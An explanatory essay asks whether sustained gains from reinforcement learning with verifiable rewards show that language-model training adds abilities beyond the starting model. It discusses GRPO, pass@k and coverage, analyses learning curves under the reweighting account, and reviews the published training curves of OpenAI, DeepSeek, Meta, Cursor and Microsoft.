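# Does sustained improvement with reinforcement learning compute count against a fixed capability ceiling?

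## What is claimed about a capability ceiling, and what would test it?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right answers more likely. Developers apply RLVR after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and often after fine-tuning on worked examples as well. The starting model is the model just before RLVR begins.

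A training step is one round of sampling and updating, and a long run has thousands of them. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 7,400 steps, testing it every 100 steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training. Researchers disagree about what it would mean if accuracy in a run like this were still rising after several thousand steps.

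According to the reweighting account, training only shifts probability among ways of answering that the starting model already has. For example, a model that used to find the right line of reasoning one time in ten might now find it nine times in ten. Such gains must eventually run out. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, under current methods, a trained model's reasoning abilities come from the starting model and stay within its limits, though they allow that better methods might exceed those limits.

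The opposing camp thinks that training can add abilities. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a method for prolonged training, whose developers argue that a long run can enable a model to solve some problems that the starting model failed even under extensive sampling. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes a mechanism in which training strengthens simple steps until the model can chain them into solutions that were absent before. Some researchers think both camps are partly right. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes an early stage in which the model favours answers that have already earned reward, which may narrow its range. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, adds that longer training can shift towards rare correct answers.

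Spending decisions can depend on this question. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a team that cancelled a planned long run because it had concluded that more training would only make existing abilities more reliable.

### How the training works

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common RLVR algorithm and is easy to follow. For each problem, the model samples a group of complete answers, including the reasoning, called rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question and scored them with a second trained model. In RLVR, a checking program scores them instead, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean score from each rollout's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, which measures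 how well it did relative to the others in its group.

If two rollouts in a group of eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm changes the model's weights to make every token (word fragment) in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, with a cap on how much a single update can change these probabilities. GRPO also includes a KL penalty, a term that penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, but many later recipes drop it, including the one Khatri and colleagues use.

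The model therefore learns only from answers it has produced itself. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that if a group of answers is all right or all wrong, every advantage in it is zero and the update is trivial. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) concludes that training gets no signal from the problems just beyond the model's reach, where it most needs new ways of reasoning. This is the best mechanical reason to expect a limit, but it is not conclusive. The same weights serve all problems, so practice on problems the model can sometimes solve may change its chances on those it cannot.

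### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, which is what people usually mean by accuracy. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a given problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this quantity over all the problems in the test.

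*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If those three problems were the whole test, the results would be as follows.

| Attempts (k) | Problem with p = 0.9 | Problem with p = 0.17 | Problem with p = 0.005 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
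| 1 | 90% | 17% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 84% | 5% | 63% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 39% | 80% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 99% | 99.8% |

The model is the same in every row. Only the number of attempts changes.

In practice p is unknown, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. They then calculate the chance that k samples picked at random from those n include a correct one, which is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

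Coverage is the set, or share, of problems that a model solves at least once within a stated number of attempts. The share is the same as pass@k, and *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in that sense. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) prefers to call it an average success rate, because "coverage" suggests that each problem either is or is not solvable. The last column of the table shows that this warning is fair.

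Pass@1 does not determine coverage. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that solves every problem half the time with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, the first model's coverage rises to 99.9%, while the second's stays at 50%.

### Three meanings of "ceiling"

The accuracy metric has a ceiling of 100%, so every accuracy curve must eventually flatten, whatever training does to the model. The effective maximum can be slightly lower if the answer key contains mistakes. Brown and colleagues found that one such mistake kept a model from reaching full coverage on a set of school mathematics problems.

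A fitted asymptote describes a particular training set-up, so it differs from a fixed capability ceiling. Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to accuracy against the logarithm of RL compute, the computation spent on the reinforcement learning stage. The level at which the curve flattens, which they call A, predicts the final score with unlimited compute. Wang and colleagues refer to A as the "asymptotic performance ceiling", which is easy to confuse with a capability ceiling. The equation holds the model and the training data fixed, and each training method gets its own A. A low value of A could mean that the starting model has little room left to improve, or that the method is poor at improving it.

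The coverage ceiling is the limit that the reweighting account sets on pass@1. If training can only make the starting model's own successes more frequent, then at best the trained model always solves every problem the starting model sometimes solves. The starting model's pass@k at large k estimates that limit, and Yue and colleagues use k = 256.

These three limits can differ for a single run. Suppose a starting model has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@256 of 80%, and its training curve seems to be levelling off at 60%. The metric's maximum is 100%, the fitted asymptote is 60% and the coverage ceiling is 80%. The levelling-off at 60% does not confirm the reweighting account, because something stopped the run 20 points short of the limit that account predicts.

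Unlike the other two ceilings, the coverage ceiling exists only relative to a sampling budget. A language model picks each token using a softmax, a function that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities and never outputs exactly zero. Every finite answer that the generation rules permit therefore has some positive probability, as *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes. As k grows without limit, such a model would solve every problem, so the coverage ceiling would rise to 100% and no longer measure anything about the model.

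Failing to find a correct answer doesn't settle the matter either. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, we can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 0.04%.

Results also depend on the sampling settings. Many evaluations cut off the least likely tokens, which reduces the probability of some answers to zero. The temperature setting controls how varied the samples are, and Chen and colleagues advise choosing it separately for each k, since more varied samples help when there are many attempts. Correct answers can also come from guessing. One of the test sets that Dragoi and colleagues use has only 30 possible answers, so a program that picked among them at random would have a pass@1 of about 3% and a pass@100 of about 97%. They propose counting a problem as solved only if the model gets it right in at least a chosen fraction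 of attempts. Yue and colleagues address guessing by reading the reasoning behind a sample of rare successes and by including coding tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

The coverage ceiling is still useful, because training also has a finite budget. An answer with a one-in-a-billion chance is effectively absent for an algorithm that samples 64 at a time. But the reweighting account needs to specify a sampling budget. Without one, it is true of any training, including training a model to copy a stronger model's answers. Yue and colleagues regard that kind of training as a real extension of what a model can do, so they have to defend the version with a budget.

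### The argument from rising accuracy

The case against a fixed ceiling can now be put as an argument:

1. If RLVR only reweights, then the starting model sets a limit on accuracy.
2. Accuracy that RLVR only reweights must flatten as it nears that limit.
3. Observed accuracy does not flatten there.
4. Therefore RLVR does more than reweight.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each premise needs its own evidence, and a rising curve is direct evidence about only one of them.

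Reweighting does not obviously imply a limit. Wu and colleagues show that, in the simplest mathematical version, reweighting multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor, which can raise the success rate from too low to observe to easily noticeable. If the starting model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 256 attempts would find no correct answer more than 97% of the time, yet reweighting could in principle raise the success rate to 90%. Accuracy would then pass the measured limit without training adding anything new in the strict sense. Defending the premise that reweighting implies a limit requires stating how rare a correct answer must be for training to be unable to amplify it, and giving evidence for that threshold.

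The claim about flattening needs a predicted learning curve that indicates roughly how much compute will be used before improvement slows, because a ceiling alone doesn't determine when that will happen. In the example above, the starting model has a pass@1 of 30% and a coverage ceiling of 80%, so reweighting could raise pass@1 by up to 50 percentage points, which might take several thousand steps.

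Continued improvement counts against a ceiling only if the curve keeps rising once it is near that ceiling. A curve that has climbed from 30% to 60% is no evidence against a limit at 80%. Accuracy and the coverage ceiling have to be measured on the same problems, and those problems have to be kept out of training. The horizontal axis should be compute rather than training steps, since the compute used per step varies with the number and length of the rollouts. The axis's scale also matters, because a curve that gains five points for every tenfold increase in compute looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis, although each further point takes more compute than the one before.

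Even a very good pass@1 curve doesn't show whether the capability ceiling is fixed. Suppose a test has 100 problems, and the starting model solves 50 of them 60% of the time and the other 50 almost never. Its pass@1 is 30%. One training run raises the success rate on the 50 solvable problems to 90%. Another leaves that rate unchanged but raises the rate on 25 of the other problems to 60%. Both runs end with a pass@1 of 45%, and their pass@1 curves could be identical throughout training. But coverage at 100 attempts is still about 50% after the first run, which only improved reliability, and about 75% after the second.

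*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also concludes from the recent literature that final success may obscure where the gains came from. Pass@1 can even rise while coverage at large k falls, and in several studies the starting model overtakes the trained one at large k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the whole curve over k.

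A pass@1 curve is much more informative when compared with the starting model's pass@k. If the trained model's pass@1 exceeded the starting model's pass@256 on the same problems, then on at least one problem the trained model would be more likely to succeed in one attempt than the starting model in 256. That would exceed the coverage ceiling at 256 attempts, but a run could add abilities without meeting this demanding standard.

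*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* sets out the more direct test, which is to sample both models the same large number of times. If pass@1 has risen but pass@k at large k has not, training has mainly made solutions the starting model could already reach more likely. The capability boundary has moved if the trained model solves problems that the starting model never solved. This conclusion also applies only to the sampling budget used, because a problem that looks new at 256 attempts may be one the starting model can solve at 10,000.

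## What learning curve should reweighting alone produce?

Under the reweighting account, training approaches an end point where all the available probability has moved to right answers. If the recipe includes a KL penalty, that penalty largely determines the end point. The speed of approach depends on how often the starting model already succeeds, because the model learns only from its own answers.

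### Where reweighting ends up

Suppose training maximizes the expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so the quantity

reward − β × log(new probability / old probability)

must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the exponential reweighting formula:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

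With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, training multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by exp(1/β). For β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, which raises a success rate of 1 in 10,000 to about 69% and a rate of 1 in a million to about 2%.

A fixed reference copy therefore imposes a limit, but a weak penalty makes that limit irrelevant. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) gives 0.001 as a typical value of β. The factor is then exp(1,000), a 435-digit number, which would raise almost any nonzero success rate to nearly 100%.

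Resetting the reference copy also loosens the limit. If training reaches the optimum and the current model then becomes the new reference, a second round multiplies the odds by exp(1/β) again. With β = 0.1, the problem whose success rate rose from 1 in a million to 2% in the first round reaches 99.8% in the second. Two full rounds have the same effect as one round with half the penalty. Wu and colleagues note that ProRL, the prolonged-training method, resets its reference periodically.

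GRPO has a different optimum because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyzes an idealized GRPO that finds the exact optimum in every round. After each round, the odds of success equal the reference copy's odds times exp(1/(βσ)), where σ is the standard deviation of the previous round's rewards (plus a tiny constant to prevent division by zero). For right-or-wrong rewards, σ is at most one half, so the exponent is at least about 2/β, and it is much larger when successes are rare. With β = 1 and a starting success rate of 10%, the success rate settles at about 45%, compared with 23% under the plain formula.

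Mroueh proves that if the recursion settles, it settles at a higher success rate than the reference copy's, provided the reference copy's rate was neither 0 nor 1. A rate of exactly zero stays at zero. In a small test on grade-school math, the average success rate of a model with half a billion parameters rose from 21% to 37.5%. In the few trajectories Mroueh plotted, questions with a measured starting rate of zero barely improved. That is weak evidence for a barrier at zero, because each measurement used 50 samples, and 50 failures in a row are compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. The success rates also stopped short of their predicted limits, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors. The theory assumes that each round reaches its optimum and leaves out GRPO's cap on the size of updates, so it describes the final success rate better than the path to it.

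### How long one problem takes

The simplest learning curve comes from one problem with two strategies, a valid one that always earns the reward and an invalid one that never does. Let p be the probability that the model picks the valid one, computed by a softmax over two raw scores. Policy gradient methods, including GRPO, change the model's weights in the direction that increases expected reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact gradient for such a choice, in which each score changes at a rate equal to its strategy's probability times the difference between that strategy's reward and the average reward.

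Here the average reward is p. The valid strategy's score therefore rises at the rate p(1 − p), and the invalid one's score falls at the same rate, so the gap between them widens at 2p(1 − p). Under a softmax, p changes at p(1 − p) times the speed of the gap, which gives

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²

The (1 − p)² factor slows improvement near 100%, and the p² factor makes it very slow at the start. Solving the equation shows that a problem with a small starting rate p₀ needs about 1/(2p₀) units of time to reach 50%, and nearly all of that time passes before the improvement is noticeable. A problem that starts at 0.1% takes about 500 units to reach 10%, then about 13 more to reach 90%.

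Other algorithms produce different waits. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares many RLVR methods by how much weight each gives to a problem with success rate p. The plain gradient gives it a weight of p(1 − p), GRPO gives it √(p(1 − p)), and MaxRL, which maximizes the logarithm of the success rate, gives it 1 − p. In the two-strategy example, these weights produce the following times to reach 50%.

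| Starting success rate | Plain policy gradient | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 54 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 32 | 4.0 |
| 0.01% | 5,009 | 100 | 5.1 |

The units depend on the learning rate, so only values within the same column can be compared. Each tenfold drop in a problem's starting success rate makes the wait about ten times longer under the plain gradient and about three times longer under GRPO, but adds a roughly constant amount under MaxRL. Easier problems come first in every column. Decugis and colleagues saw the same tendency when they trained on software engineering tasks. The plain-gradient method mainly turned middling success rates into high ones, while MaxRL concentrated more on hard problems.

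### Many problems at once

A benchmark averages over problems of very different difficulty, which smooths out the individual jumps. Suppose the starting success rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10% down to 0.01%, so that as many problems lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. Suppose also that each problem follows the plain-gradient equation independently. The illustrative figures below are calculated from that equation, not measured in a training run.

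| Training time | Problem starting at 10% | Starting at 1% | Starting at 0.1% | Starting at 0.01% | Average over all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 80% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 7% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 0.12% | 0.01% | 42% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 0.01% | 77% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Average accuracy rises about 35 points between 10 and 100 units of time and about 35 more between 100 and 1,000, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic time axis. It then flattens because no hard problems are left. If the starting rates had extended down to 1 in a million, the rise would have lasted about 100 times as long, at roughly 20 points for each tenfold increase in time.

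Reweighting alone can therefore produce a long log-linear curve. Its slope depends on how thinly the problems are spread over levels of difficulty, and it plateaus when training has exploited the rarest successes it can use. Much of the learning curve can therefore be predicted from the starting model's pass@k curve. In the example, the starting model's pass@100 is 42%, the same as the trained model's pass@1 after 100 time units. The exact match depends on the choice of time unit, but the two curves have similar shapes because the problems that the starting model solves more often contribute earlier to both.

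A different mix of problems would give a different curve. Decugis and colleagues note that if the distribution of success rates near zero follows a power law, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts does too. The curve also depends on the algorithm. Under GRPO's weighting, the same set of problems would take about half as many orders of magnitude of training time. Under MaxRL's, average accuracy would rise closer to linearly with training time. A log-linear curve is therefore consistent with reweighting but isn't enough to establish it.

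### The limit set by rollouts

These calculations use the exact gradient, as if the model could sample every possible answer at every step. Real training estimates the gradient from a handful of rollouts. With 16 rollouts per visit to a problem, a model with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 produces at least one right answer about once in 625 visits. On the other visits, the problem provides GRPO with no learning signal.

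Few runs come back to a problem that often. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 math problems for 200 steps, using 512 problems per step and 16 rollouts for each. Each problem came up about twice. Of the problems the model could initially solve only once in 10,000 attempts, it would find a right answer to about one in 300 during training.

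If problems had no effect on one another, reweighting could amplify a success only if it was common enough to appear among the run's rollouts on that problem. Cheng and colleagues' run used about 34 rollouts per problem. Yue and colleagues estimate the coverage ceiling from 256 attempts per problem, equivalent to 16 visits with 16 rollouts each. A longer run samples each problem more and can amplify rarer successes, so a coverage ceiling measured at a fixed k may be too low for a run of thousands of steps.

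Sampling doesn't remove the slow start either. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that, for a single repeated choice like the one above, updates based on samples still converge on the best option. But the bound on the remaining error contains a constant that can be very large after a bad start, and the sampled method has the same long plateaus as the exact method.

### Strategies that work some of the time

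A model's methods usually work only some of the time. Chen, Li and Zou treat solving a problem as picking a reasoning pattern and then carrying it out. They assume that each pattern's success rate stays constant during training, so only the choice of pattern changes. The exponential formula then applies with the pattern's success rate in place of the reward. As β approaches zero, the model ends up always using its most successful pattern.

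Under this strict version, the limit on pass@1 is below the coverage ceiling. If the best pattern for a problem works 80% of the time, pass@1 on that problem can't rise above 80%, even though five independent attempts would almost certainly include a success.

The paper proves that training converges quickly if the starting model's overall accuracy is already higher than the success rate of every pattern except the best one. Otherwise a second-best pattern can slow convergence, because it also beats the average and so training reinforces it too. Mei and colleagues give an example with three options whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the model started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, it converged quickly. When they swapped the first two probabilities, it needed more than 7,000 iterations to move away from the option with reward 0.9. Once the model's average reward is nearly 0.9,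 the best option is only slightly better than average and still rare, so its probability grows very slowly.

For language models, Chen, Li and Zou derive an upper bound on when this stage ends. The bound can grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern becomes rarer relative to the alternatives, though the actual wait may be much shorter. Either way, a run can stay on a plateau for a long time and then improve without acquiring a new pattern, so someone who stopped it on the plateau would mistake the plateau for a ceiling.

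Their experiments give stronger support to the selection story than to the assumption of constant success rates. On number puzzles, long arithmetic and harder math problems, the trained models shifted towards patterns that worked more often, but the success rates of individual patterns stayed stable only in some cases. For two of the three kinds of task, another language model sorted the answers into patterns, and the authors say these categories need further validation.

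### Transfer between problems

Cheng and colleagues drop the assumption of constant success rates and add transfer between problems. In their setup, the model picks a strategy from a finite shared library and then produces an answer, and training can improve both stages. They represent each problem as a fixed list of numbers, called its features. The overlap between two problems' features determines how strongly training on one affects the other.

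On the training problems, they recover the exponential formula for both stages. Their equation for the learning speed reduces to the 2p²(1 − p)² derived above when there is one valid strategy and one invalid strategy, the features have unit length, and the penalty approaches zero.

Their transfer theorem covers problems outside the training set. Each strategy's total support is the sum of the support it gets from the training problems, weighted by feature overlap. As the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, the trained model uses only the strategies with the most support, in the same proportions to each other as in the starting model. Suppose the starting model picks strategy A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%, and only C works on a new problem. If B and C tie for the most support, the success rate on that problem goes to 2.5%, which is C's share of the 40% that B and C had together. The success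 rate goes to 100% if C alone has the most support, and to zero if A and B tie for the most.

Coverage can therefore move in either direction, and a further theorem gives sufficient conditions for each. Take a budget of 1,024 attempts per problem:

- Coverage falls by more than 10 percentage points if training eliminates every valid strategy on at least 20% of the problems, and no more than 5% of the problems had starting success rates of 0.29% or less.
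- Coverage rises by more than 5 points if at least 20% of the problems start at 0.024% or less, and after training no more than 5% are still at or below 0.29%.

These figures come from applying the theorem to a budget of 1,024 and a share of 20%, but it holds for other values too. The theorem assumes that a valid strategy always leads to a right answer, which isolates the choice of strategy. In the second case, the trained model solves problems that the starting model would usually fail 1,024 times in a row, even though the library of strategies hasn't changed.

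### Deriving the scaling curves

Cheng and colleagues also use their model to explain the two curves that researchers usually fit to RL compute: the S-shaped log-sigmoid curve, which Khatri and colleagues use, and the log-linear curve, which never flattens. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) treats the log-linear curve as a local approximation to the log-sigmoid curve because its runs were too short to determine the plateau.

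The scaling theorems apply to a stretch of training in which the probability of choosing a valid strategy on the training problem rises from a to b. Over that stretch, some log-sigmoid curve and some log-linear curve each match the benchmark score with an error of order (b − a)², so halving b − a cuts the error to roughly a quarter. The proofs assume a single training problem, execution that has stopped improving, and equal probabilities within the valid strategies and within the invalid ones. They also use training time in place of compute.

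The paper gives inconsistent bounds on the approximation's error. The main text puts them below 1% for intervals spanning up to 30%. The appendix gives bounds of a few percentage points, including 4.9 points for the log-sigmoid curve and 1.75 for the log-linear curve when the probability rises from 65% to 95%. The appendix's figures are more reliable, because putting its settings into the log-linear theorem does give 1.75. The test score in that example rises by only about five points, so the log-linear bound allows an error of about a third of the gain.

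A 30-point interval may also span very little compute. If the valid strategy starts at 10%, the rise from 30% to 60% increases training time from about 4.8 units to 7.5, or by just over half. If it starts at 0.1%, the same rise adds only 0.5% to training time. The theorems therefore give little direct support for straight lines spanning several orders of magnitude of compute.

The model's transfer equation is more useful for that purpose. Under this equation, the log-odds of choosing a valid strategy on a related test problem rise by the increase on the training problem times the feature overlap. Late in training, the odds on the training problem grow roughly in proportion to time, so with an overlap of 0.5 the odds on the test problem grow with the square root of time.

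If a training problem starts at a 10% success rate and a test problem at 1%, with that overlap and no KL penalty, the test problem's success rate is about 6% after 10 units, 29% after 100, 57% after 1,000 and 81% after 10,000. By 100 units the model already solves the training problem more than 99% of the time, but further improvement there still raises the test score. Accuracy on held-out problems could therefore keep rising long after training accuracy appears to have leveled off. This would be hard to sustain with 16 rollouts, because after 1,000 units only about one in 125 visits to the training problem would produce a group with any wrong answers, and the model would learn nothing from the other visits.

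### How far the assumptions can be trusted

Assuming a fixed library of strategies settles part of the question in advance, because every improvement must then come from choosing or executing existing strategies. The coverage theorem shows that reweighting alone can widen coverage, but not that this is what happens in practice. There is also no agreed way to list a model's strategies. If any sequence of text counts as one, the claim that training adds none is as uninformative as a coverage ceiling stated without a sampling budget.

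If a model gets each step of a 20-step solution right half the time, it completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the success rate on the long problem rises to 36%, even if training never included a correct answer to it. This is reweighting at the level of steps, though it looks like a new ability when only whole solutions are counted. It also avoids the limit set by rollouts on the long problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* proposes a mechanism of this kind. Cheng and colleagues exclude much of this effect from their analysis of test problems because they assume that better execution on training problems doesn't carry over.

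The transfer theorem also makes the strong assumption that features are frozen. Real training updates the weights that determine how the model represents a problem, so two problems that had little in common at the start may come to share a method. The theorem can't represent that change, so its forecasts could be too high or too low.

The scaling theorems also leave out interactions between training problems, because they model only one problem. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyzes training on a mixture of shorter and longer tasks. Its theory predicts long plateaus followed by sudden jumps when the gaps in difficulty are large. When the gaps are moderate, progress on each task leads smoothly into progress on the next. Decugis and colleagues cite work showing that gradients from problems of different difficulty can interfere with each other. The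 worked average above treats problems as independent, which leaves out both effects, so real waiting times could be shorter or longer.

### What the account allows and what it forbids

Reweighting alone can produce a steady rise in accuracy over thousands of steps, or a long plateau followed by a late jump. It can even widen coverage at any sampling budget that researchers can practically use. Defenders of the reweighting account hold different versions of it, and these rule out different results.

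If each method's success rate stays constant during training, pass@1 on any problem cannot exceed the success rate of the starting model's best method for it. Researchers can test whether the rates stay constant by having the trained model continue from the same partial solutions as the starting model, which is how Chen, Li and Zou measured success rates. If the trained model finishes them correctly more often, training has improved how well it carries out methods as well as which ones it chooses.

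Without transfer, reweighting alone also can't improve performance on problems that have never earned a reward. If none of a run's rollouts solved a particular problem, any later improvement on it must have come from training on other problems. A defender of the reweighting account can attribute the improvement to shared strategies or steps, but then has to identify training problems where those strategies or steps earned rewards. Improvement on a whole family of problems with no rewarded relatives would be much harder to explain.

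The order in which problems improve provides another test. Under all three weightings in the first table, problems with higher starting success rates improve sooner. Transfer between problems will produce exceptions, but if late gains came mostly from problems that the starting model already solved fairly often, the rarity of correct solutions would not explain the delay.

That test matters because a model can learn very quickly to choose between options it already has. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour mainly at a few points where its choice between lines of reasoning is uncertain. A method aimed at those points matched or beat full reinforcement learning, using tens of problems and minutes on a single GPU. If that is all reweighting involves, a run that is still improving after thousands of steps needs further explanation.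 The best explanation consistent with reweighting is a long tail of rare successes, which can be tested by sampling the starting model very heavily on the problems that improved last.

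## What do AI companies' published curves show?

AI companies have carried out some of the largest reinforcement learning runs, and several have published learning curves. The curves appear mostly in product announcements and technical reports, which often omit the units of compute or the name of the starting model. Most of the math curves show scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam for strong high school students. The coding curves show scores on LiveCodeBench (competitive programming problems), SWE-bench Verified (tasks from real software projects) or a company's own tests.

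| Curve | Horizontal axis | Problems scored | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 (September 2024) | Training compute over a 100-fold range, no absolute units | AIME | Not disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | Training steps | AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 base model |
| OpenAI o1 and o3 (April 2025) | Probably RL compute, over a 10,000-fold range, no absolute units | AIME | Not disclosed; two models share the chart |
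| Cursor Composer 2 (March 2026) | Progress through RL training | Held-out coding tasks | Kimi K2.5, after further pretraining and a short fine-tuning |
| Meta Muse Spark (April 2026) | Training steps | Training problems and, separately, a held-out set | Meta's own pretrained model |
| Microsoft MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) | Many thousands of training steps | AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench Verified | Microsoft's own pretrained model, with newer versions swapped in during the math and science run |

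### The early curves: OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI

The best-known chart comes from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, the company's first reasoning model. One panel plots pass@1 accuracy on AIME against training compute, and the other against the compute spent on answering. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and accuracy rises smoothly in both panels. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) estimates from the chart that accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% as training compute grew 100-fold. The announcement doesn't state whether the points come from a single run, or how OpenAI checked its training data for AIME problems.

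When it released o3, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had increased both training compute and thinking at test time by another order of magnitude and still saw clear gains. A chart in the launch video plots o1 and o3 on the same compute axis. Ord reads it as showing accuracy on a version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, of which o1 covers the first three. The presenters did not explain the axis, but Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that it most likely shows RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 already scores about 25%, which would be surprising for a model with a ten-thousandth of o3's total training compute.

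This rise could have stayed within what o1 could already do with repeated sampling. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 samples. The scoring function can only pick answers o1 produced, so o1's pass@1,000 was at least 93%, which is higher than o3's 88%. The comparison is loose, because the charts use different versions of the exam and o1 had already been through RL. But it suggests that even after a long RL run, reweighting the answers a model can already produce can still raise its accuracy a lot.

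DeepSeek-R1-Zero gives a cleaner curve because its starting point is public. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that DeepSeek applied RL to its DeepSeek-V3 base model with no other post-training. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Epoch AI describes the curve in the original paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), as roughly log-linear in training steps. The model's answers grew longer during training, so later steps used more compute than earlier ones.

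Two estimates put DeepSeek's RL compute well below its pretraining compute, but they differ on how far below. Khatri and colleagues estimate that R1-Zero's RL stage took about 100,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, or 3.75% of pretraining compute. Epoch AI's figure for R1, which DeepSeek released alongside R1-Zero, is about 20%, but Epoch warns that it involves many uncertainties.

Ord reproduces a chart of compute for xAI's Grok models from the July 2025 launch video for Grok 4. The chart suggests that RL compute had grown to match pretraining compute, but it doesn't include scores, so it can't show how much the extra compute improved accuracy.

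### The 2026 curves

Two of the 2026 curves include repeated sampling as well as pass@1. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), pass@1 and pass@16 both grow log-linearly with RL steps on the training problems. A separate plot shows that accuracy also rises on held-out tasks. Meta concludes that RL is making the model more reliable without reducing the diversity of its reasoning.

That conclusion is compatible with reweighting. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 20%, that chance becomes 97%, even if the model uses only methods it already had. To test for a coverage ceiling, Meta would have to compare the trained model with the starting model on held-out problems, with far more attempts at each.

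The number of steps is also a poor guide to Muse Spark's compute. Meta penalized long thinking during training, and on tests such as AIME the model's reasoning became longer, then much shorter, then longer again.

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, draws a stronger conclusion in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). During RL training, average and best-of-K performance (the best of K attempts) both rose on held-out tasks, some of which came from Cursor engineers' coding sessions. Cursor infers that RL is "not merely reweighting a fixed pool of reasoning paths" but also widening the range of problems the model can solve with repeated sampling.

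The result is good evidence against an unavoidable trade-off between average performance and coverage. The further inference doesn't follow, because reweighting alone can also widen coverage. Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice, so the model couldn't improve by returning to a problem until it happened to find a solution, and its gains had to carry over from one problem to another.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports "log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps" from a model that had never been trained on reasoning traces. Microsoft removed duplicates and near-duplicates of its reported math, science and competitive coding benchmarks from the corresponding training problems. That makes the held-out scores more credible, but the curves don't describe one model trained under fixed conditions.

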